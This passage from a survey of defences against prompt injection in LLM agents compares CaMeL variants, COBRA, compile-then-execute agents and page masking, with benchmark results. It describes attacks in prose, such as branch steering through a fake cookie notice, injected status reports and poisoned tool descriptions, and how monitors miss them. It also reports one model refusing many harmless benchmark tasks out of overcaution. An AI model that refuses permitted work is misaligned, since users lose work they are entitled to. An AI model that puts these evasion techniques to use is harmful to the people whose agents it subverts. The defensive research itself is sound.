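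| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
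| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this further drop modest and note that the confidence intervals for the two configurations overlap for every model.

The models in that average differed widely. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while Flash Lite gained six. The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference for GPT-4.1. If its true success rates were equal, a 16-point gap on 112 tasks would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than a third of the tasks they could still complete with CaMeL in each agent.

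The total loss of utility was generally smaller for stronger models, but five models are too few to establish a trend, and Fable 5 lost more than twice as many points as GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench. Even with GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced utility on MultiAgentDojo by about 21 points.

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo results are hard to interpret because it refused many harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that it recognised features of a benchmark built around prompt injection and became overcautious. The 52 refusals mentioned earlier can't all have come from the undefended runs, because the model completed 67 of the 97 tasks without CaMeL. The count probably includes any task that Fable 5 refused in at least one configuration. On the other 45 tasks, its utility was 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% in both CaMeL configurations, a much smaller loss than on the full set.

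Most of the failures occurred because the planning models had to commit to a program before seeing any results. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The orchestrator's program then used the wrong data without detecting the substitution. The laptop task could fail in the same way if a shop had stopped selling the laptop and the browser agent returned the price of last year's model.

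The planning models also needed to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added it to all the tool descriptions, which they considered a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a company's own databases, but a browser agent visiting unfamiliar shops has no such description of their pages and must rely on a quarantined model to extract what it needs.

### Agents that share memory or talk as equals

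Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when the agents form a tree, with each agent called by a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think they could extend it to agents with several parents, as long as no chain of calls leads back to an agent already in it. Each new parent would start a fresh session with the child, because if the child remembered an earlier session, untrusted text from one parent's task could influence its plan for another's.

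Extending the guarantee is harder when agents write to a shared memory, leave messages in a queue or communicate as peers. Such a system may have no parent whose message counts as the user's request, and no single call at which an interpreter can separate instructions from data. For these cases, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose the general principle that information should not become more trusted merely by passing from one agent to another. They haven't yet shown how to enforce it outside a tree of agents.

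Other systems check some of these additional routes. *DelegateGuard* (2026) places a monitor outside the language model that must approve every operation that moves data, including writing to memory and handing work to a new agent. SafeFlow, which Zhou and Zhang review, attaches risk labels to a graph of tasks, messages, tool calls and agents' internal states. SafeFlow covers more kinds of communication than multi-CaMeL, but a model assigns the labels, so they may be wrong.

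Arranging agents in a tree doesn't secure them by itself. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study using artificial tasks, concludes that communication structure alone doesn't show whether a multi-agent system is safe. Its experiments also show that even if a monitor rejects every invalid proof of authorisation, a compromised agent that is entitled to sign can still make a false claim that satisfies the policy.

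Peters-Gill and colleagues left security policies out of their tests because any choice would have been arbitrary and affected the results. Their argument that policies can work across the whole tree is plausible, but they did not measure how many attacks such policies would stop or how many legitimate tasks they would block.

Provenance alone also wouldn't be enough to enforce some limits. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each agent obeys its own limit, but together they buy two. If the item were the laptop, correct labels on the price and delivery address wouldn't prevent the second order. The system would need a shared record in which one agent reserves the purchase so that the other can't make it too.

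*APPA* (2026) instead lets an agent change its plan. The agent starts a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material. The copy inherits the conversation so far but can return only an answer in a restricted format to the original agent, which can then choose its next step.

### Comparison with Magentic-One

Fourney and colleagues designed Magentic-One's workers to contribute to a shared conversation, and the orchestrator needs to read their replies, so it differs from these trees even though it also has an orchestrator and specialised workers.

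| | Multi-CaMeL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker's planning model reads | Its parent's message, but not the contents of variables | The team's shared conversation |
| When the orchestrator writes instructions | In a program, before it receives any results | One at a time, after reading the latest replies |
| What happens to a worker's reply | The program stores it as a value | The orchestrator's model reads it, and the software broadcasts it |
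| What a worker remembers | Nothing from earlier calls | The conversation since the last change of plan |
| What happens when a step fails | The program takes a branch written in advance, or the task fails | The orchestrator can try another agent or change the plan |

The rule that messages must not depend on tool outputs would stop Magentic-One's orchestrator from basing the wording of its instructions on WebSurfer's reports, as it does now.

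Microsoft's current versions have the same conflict. Separating instructions from data in the orchestrator's messages would achieve little as long as every agent in Microsoft's group chat can still read the page's text in the transcript. Microsoft recommends the magentic pattern for problems whose solution path isn't known in advance, which a fixed program handles worst. When Microsoft announced the stable release in July 2026, it presented the manager's freedom to revise the plan as a main selling point.

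Redesigning the laptop system around multi-CaMeL would stop the orchestrator and Coder from treating a false status report on a shop's page as an instruction, because the report would remain a value that neither planning model could see. But ComputerTerminal has no planning model and runs whatever code it receives. If the orchestrator's program sent it text from the page as code, commands in that text could still run on the machine. The developer would need a policy that lets ComputerTerminal run only code from a trusted source.

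Agent Framework lets developers wrap one agent as a function that another agent can call. This is a better starting point than the magentic pattern because the agents don't share a conversation. However, the function takes the request as ordinary text, so boundary laundering could occur even if every agent ran CaMeL. The developer would have to add a separate channel for data and an interpreter that enforces the separation.

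## Planning before the page has been seen

A planning model can write a program in advance only if the effect of each step is known beforehand. CaMeL meets this condition because each tool has a name and a documented effect, such as sending an email. A browser agent's actions are mostly clicks, typing and scrolling. A click at the same point might open a product page, place an order or delete an account, depending on what the page shows there, and many buttons appear only after an earlier click. Ordinary browser agents are reactive, meaning they look at the page before choosing each action, which exposes them to injected instructions.

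### A branch for every likely screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, keeps CaMeL's fixed plan but adds a quarantined vision model that looks at screenshots. NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", after three steps that recur throughout each plan:

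1. The vision model describes the screen, or software lists the page's text and buttons.
2. A quarantined model compares that description with a statement in the plan, such as that a cookie notice is visible. Its yes-or-no answer selects a branch that the planning model has already written.
3. The vision model finds the coordinates of the button that the branch needs, and the software clicks there.

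For the second shop in the laptop task, the plan could check whether the page shows a warranty. If it doesn't, the plan could look for a tab labelled "specifications", then one labelled "details", and then scroll down. The planning model receives no record of which branch ran.

The plans are long because they have to cover screens the agent may never see. The table compares them with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, whose tools have fixed meanings.

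| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA on computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Roughly half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that go unused in a given attempt. About 24 of the plan's 40 branches depend on a quarantined model's output, compared with about two in an AgentDojo plan.

Some routines appear in almost every plan, such as dismissing cookie notices and retrying failed clicks. Foerster and colleagues added advice on these routines to the planning model's standing instructions. With this advice and the yes-or-no check, the system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them.

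### What "57% of performance" means

Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report pass@*k*, the share of tasks a system solves at least once in *k* independent attempts. This is an upper bound on what a user would get, because it assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt. Repeated attempts may be harmless when an agent is editing a spreadsheet, but not when it is buying a laptop, because each attempt could place another order.

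The paper's main result is that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone with a limit of 15 steps, solved 109 tasks in one attempt each. CaMeL-NOVA, using Claude to read the screen, solved 62 of those tasks (57%) within five attempts. It solved 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which is the fairer comparison because Claude also had only one. If every task had the same 28% chance of being solved on each attempt, CaMeL-NOVA would have solved about 81% within five, so some tasks were probably beyond it however many plans it tried.

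The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open-source model that operates screens. Its score rose from 24.4% to 29.0%, but the 24.4% was measured with one attempt and the 29.0% with three. CaMeL-NOVA scored 22.0% on first attempts.

The choice of planning model made a large difference. On a subset of 17 tasks, the system solved 12 with GPT-5 as planner and 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may therefore plan better than these results suggest.

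### Branch steering

A fixed plan stops a page from adding an action, but the page still affects which branch runs and where a click lands. In branch steering, an attacker puts misleading content on the page so that a quarantined model gives a false report. The software then follows a harmful branch that the planning model wrote for a legitimate purpose.

In one demonstration, the attacker controlled an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The vision model misidentified it as a real notice, the agent followed its plan and clicked to dismiss it, and the browser opened the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity held because every action was in the plan, but it does not guarantee that the reports used to select a branch are true. A CaMeL policy can forbid an email to an untrusted recipient, but it cannot apply the same check to a click, which has no recipient.

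The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can send the agent to another site with one false report about something that nearly every plan handles. To divert a payment, the attacker needs a plan that already includes one, an agent that is logged in at that moment, and at least two false reports that are consistent with each other. An attacker could do little harm if the plan only compared laptops, but could try to divert the payment if the plan also included buying one.

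Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false reports by cross-checking them. In the basic version, a second model compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. It caught 6 of 10 fake cookie notices but raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. In the stronger version, a model from another company also examined the screenshot. This version caught 5 of 10 attacks of a more advanced kind and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 harmless tasks.

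The samples are small, but the checks clearly missed many attacks and interrupted legitimate tasks, mostly by mistaking real cookie notices for fakes. An attack using a subtly altered image evaded the stronger check too. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and adding the stronger check raised this to 6.6 times.

### Limiting what each branch can do

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, accept that a page may mislead the agent and restrict what the agent can then do. In their system, COBRA, before the agent opens a page, the planning model still writes a branching program, but it also limits which sites each branch may contact, which tools it may call and which values certain fields may hold.

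During the run, ordinary software intercepts each outgoing web request and tool call and compares it with the limits of the current branch. COBRA checks the request that a click produces, so it doesn't have to work out what the click means. If a branch allows a price of $40, the software blocks a request with $80 in the price field. A nested branch inherits the outer branch's limits, and its own permissions end when the program leaves it.

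If the user has approved a description of a site's operations, such as posting a comment or creating an access key, COBRA can restrict each branch to particular operations on that site. Otherwise, it can restrict only which sites the branch contacts.

This difference was decisive in a test on 19 WASP attacks that tried to make unauthorised web requests. Without site descriptions, COBRA blocked the five that contacted another site, but the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on all succeeded. With descriptions, it blocked all 19. Two other WASP attacks altered only the wording of a permitted message, a change these limits can't detect.

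The researchers also built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks for testing branch steering and related attacks. On the 74 attacks that all the systems could run, an ordinary reactive agent failed 90.5% of the time and CaMeL-NOVA failed 87.8% of the time. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark, including these 74. It kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's utility on harmless versions of the tasks.

That zero depends on the planning model writing the right limits. When Zingrillo and colleagues compared its limits with their own for 30 cases, 28 matched. Of the other two, one was too strict and one was loose enough to allow an unauthorised operation. A 1-in-30 rate of loose limits would matter in everyday use, although an attacker would still have to find and exploit each one.

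Planning blind also remains costly. The next table shows the share of 361 computer tasks that each model completed within five attempts.

| Model operating the screen | Reactive agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 23.5% | 36.8%, with GPT-5 as planner |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5%, with the same model as planner |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8%, with the same model as planner |

UI-TARS did better because it gained a much stronger planner. When one model both planned and operated the screen, COBRA's task completion rate was 12 to 17 percentage points lower than the reactive agent's. Merging five candidate plans into one recovered some of the loss on the first attempt. With UI-TARS operating the screen, merging raised the number of tasks solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

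In the laptop task, COBRA could restrict the second shop's branch to contacting only that shop. A fake specifications tab that led to another site would then fail, but the customer's complaint could still distort the warranty figure, because the branch is allowed to read the page.

Buying the laptop could go wrong in other ways. If the shop's checkout request contains only the item's number, it gives COBRA no price to compare with the user's budget. A missing delivery address could also stop the purchase. In 11 tasks with a missing value, such as an address, COBRA completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value and none when the user told it to use the record on file. If a confirmation got lost, a planned fallback might place the order twice, though the researchers did not test this.

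### Programs built from website functions

In their May 2026 position paper, Piet and colleagues propose giving the agent named functions for actions such as searching a shop's products or adding an item to the cart. Each function has declared input and output types and documented effects. The approach, which they call compile-and-execute, applies the code-then-execute pattern to websites, using steps whose meaning doesn't change from page to page.

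For the headphone request described earlier, a program could search for headphones, discard anything above $200, sort the rest by rating and add the first to the cart. The fake cookie notice would not work on such a program, because checked code determines which button each function presses. CaMeL-NOVA instead relies on a vision model to find the button.

The core of the laptop task might look like this:

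```
for shop in shops:
    laptop = shop.get_product(model)
    if laptop.warranty_years is missing:
        report(shop.name, "no warranty listed")
    else:
        save(shop.name, laptop.price / laptop.warranty_years)
```

The second shop's function would itself handle the specifications tab. If it took the warranty from there, the customer's complaint could not change the number, because reviews would come from a different function. If the shop described its warranty only in a paragraph of text, a quarantined model would have to read it, and mistakes could occur again.

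### The WebArena analysis

To find out how many web tasks suit this approach, Piet and colleagues examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark with copies of six kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, they judged whether someone could write the program in advance from the user's request and the function descriptions alone. A different annotator labelled each site's tasks, and all six annotators then reviewed the labels together.

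They judged all 860 tasks compatible. For 699 of them (81%), the program would need no model while running. The other 161 would need a quarantined model to interpret content, for example to decide whether a review was negative. The share of tasks needing no model varied by site, and was only 2 of 23 for Wikipedia.

Piet and colleagues did not build or run an agent for this analysis, and they assumed that every site has a complete and trustworthy set of functions. The result therefore shows that suitable programs could exist, but not that a model could write them or that today's websites could support them. WebArena's tasks are also better defined than many real requests.

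### An agent that writes such programs

In November 2026, Chow, Zhu and colleagues, members of the same research group, described a working agent called Baya in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*. They wrote functions by hand for four WebArena sites. Without access to the live site, Baya searches a catalogue of these functions, writes a Python program and tests it on simulated responses. A separate process then runs the program.

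If the program fails, Baya can revise it up to three times. It receives an error message, such as a notice that a search filter is invalid, but the message must not contain anything from the site's content. This allows limited replanning, provided the functions' error messages follow that rule.

The table shows results averaged across models and sites. One of the reactive agents could use both the browser and the functions available to Baya.

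| | Baya | Reactive agent with functions and browser | Reactive agent with browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| WASP runs in which the agent began to follow an injection | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |
| Time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |

Baya's higher utility is surprising for a secure system, but its advantage was uneven. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it beat the better reactive agent by only 2.4 points overall and did worse on both shopping sites. Reordering an item there takes one click in the browser, but a program has to find the old order, create a cart and supply the address and payment details.

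The researchers also left out 42 tasks that were ambiguous or unworkable and 31 that involved more than one site, which probably helped Baya. The laptop task uses three shops, so it is the kind of multi-site task they left out.

The security result is weaker evidence for Baya than it appears. Attackers achieved their final goal against a reactive agent in only one of the tested conditions, in 5.6% of runs, so there were few successful attacks for Baya to prevent. The stronger argument for its security is that its planning model never reads the site's content. Baya is not designed to prevent outcome manipulation.

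### Who builds and checks the functions

Few websites offer a complete set of functions. The forum software in WebArena provides only 16, which cover a third of the forum's tasks. Piet and colleagues say developers can fill the gaps with scripts that operate a browser in the background, as Chow and colleagues later did, but someone has to update those scripts whenever a site changes. Piet and colleagues call this an infrastructure problem and hope that sites will eventually publish suitable functions themselves.

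Site owners may not want to describe their sites' operations for agents, since some depend on human visitors for advertising income, as Zingrillo and colleagues point out. Their tool, MESA, explores a site and drafts the description. Without human corrections, the drafts covered everything needed for 18 of 25 web tasks, so a developer would still have to complete many of the drafts by hand.

Someone must also check that the functions match their descriptions, because the planning model relies on those descriptions. A function described as fetching reviews might also send data to an attacker. If a language model writes the functions after exploring a live site, an injection in a review could corrupt them and affect every later program that calls them. Piet and colleagues therefore want developers to write the functions by hand or validate them before use, for example by building them from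 a site's source code, checking each one's web requests automatically and having a person review it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this for large numbers of sites.

Using functions that a site supplies while the agent is working would not be a safe shortcut. Experiments in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) showed that an agent's plans are highly sensitive to changes in tools' names and descriptions. COBRA reduces this risk by storing a digital fingerprint of each description the user approves and asking for approval again if the description changes.

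### When nobody can write the plan in advance

Piet and colleagues show how a fixed program can be inflexible using the example of a user who misspells "furniture" in a request. A reactive agent would correct the spelling after the search found nothing, but a program might just report no results. They suggest asking the user about unclear requests before writing the program, adding more retries, or running several versions of a program that only reads data and choosing the best result.

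Some tasks depend on instructions that the agent finds along the way, such as a request to read the user's email and follow the instructions in it. Open-ended research is similarly hard to plan in advance, since what the agent finds on one page determines where it looks next. Piet and colleagues concede that reactive agents are better for exploration, for sites that change often and for work across many sites. They argue that these cases should be exceptions, and that an agent should not silently become reactive when its program fails.

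They propose three safer responses to a failure. The software can stop and report the error, or it can have the planning model write a new program using only a standard error code and the user's clarification. If the user agrees, it can also switch to a reactive agent with fewer permissions, such as read-only access. That would be enough to find the prices and warranties in the laptop task.

This is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up control-flow integrity for the reactive part of the task. A research assistant that reads dozens of unfamiliar sites would spend most of its time working reactively, and its safety would then depend on how tightly its capabilities were restricted.

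### Hiding only part of the page

The planning model can see part of a page if software can separate the site's own content from third-party content. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace reviews, advertisements and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. The agent sees the rest and chooses its next action as usual. If it needs information from a hidden part, a quarantined model can answer in a narrow format, such as a number or a date.

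Masking the untrusted parts of a page takes less preparation than a set of functions. On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 rules per site were enough to mark those parts. The protection fails if a label is wrong or the site's owner is dishonest. When Chow and colleagues compared the two approaches on GitLab, no attack succeeded against either, but masking completed 75.3% of tasks and Baya completed 92.9%.

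A false answer about a hidden review can still influence a click. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds rules about where data may go and when untrusted content may influence an action. The user lists the sites they trust, and those sites' owners label the parts of their pages. If untrusted content has influenced a click on a trusted site, the system prompts the user before proceeding.

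Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES against an attacker who could dictate a model's answer whenever the model read untrusted text. SPIDES blocked every attack, while 4.6% to 6.8% succeeded against masking alone. SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model.

If the user trusted all three laptop shops, an agent using SPIDES could read the prices, notice that the second shop's warranty was missing and open the specifications tab without a prewritten branch for that case. The customer's complaint would stay hidden. But if the user's list left out one of the shops, SPIDES would hide everything on that shop's pages, including the price and the name of the tab. The agent could reveal that text, but would then need the user's approval for later clicks on the trusted shops' sites.
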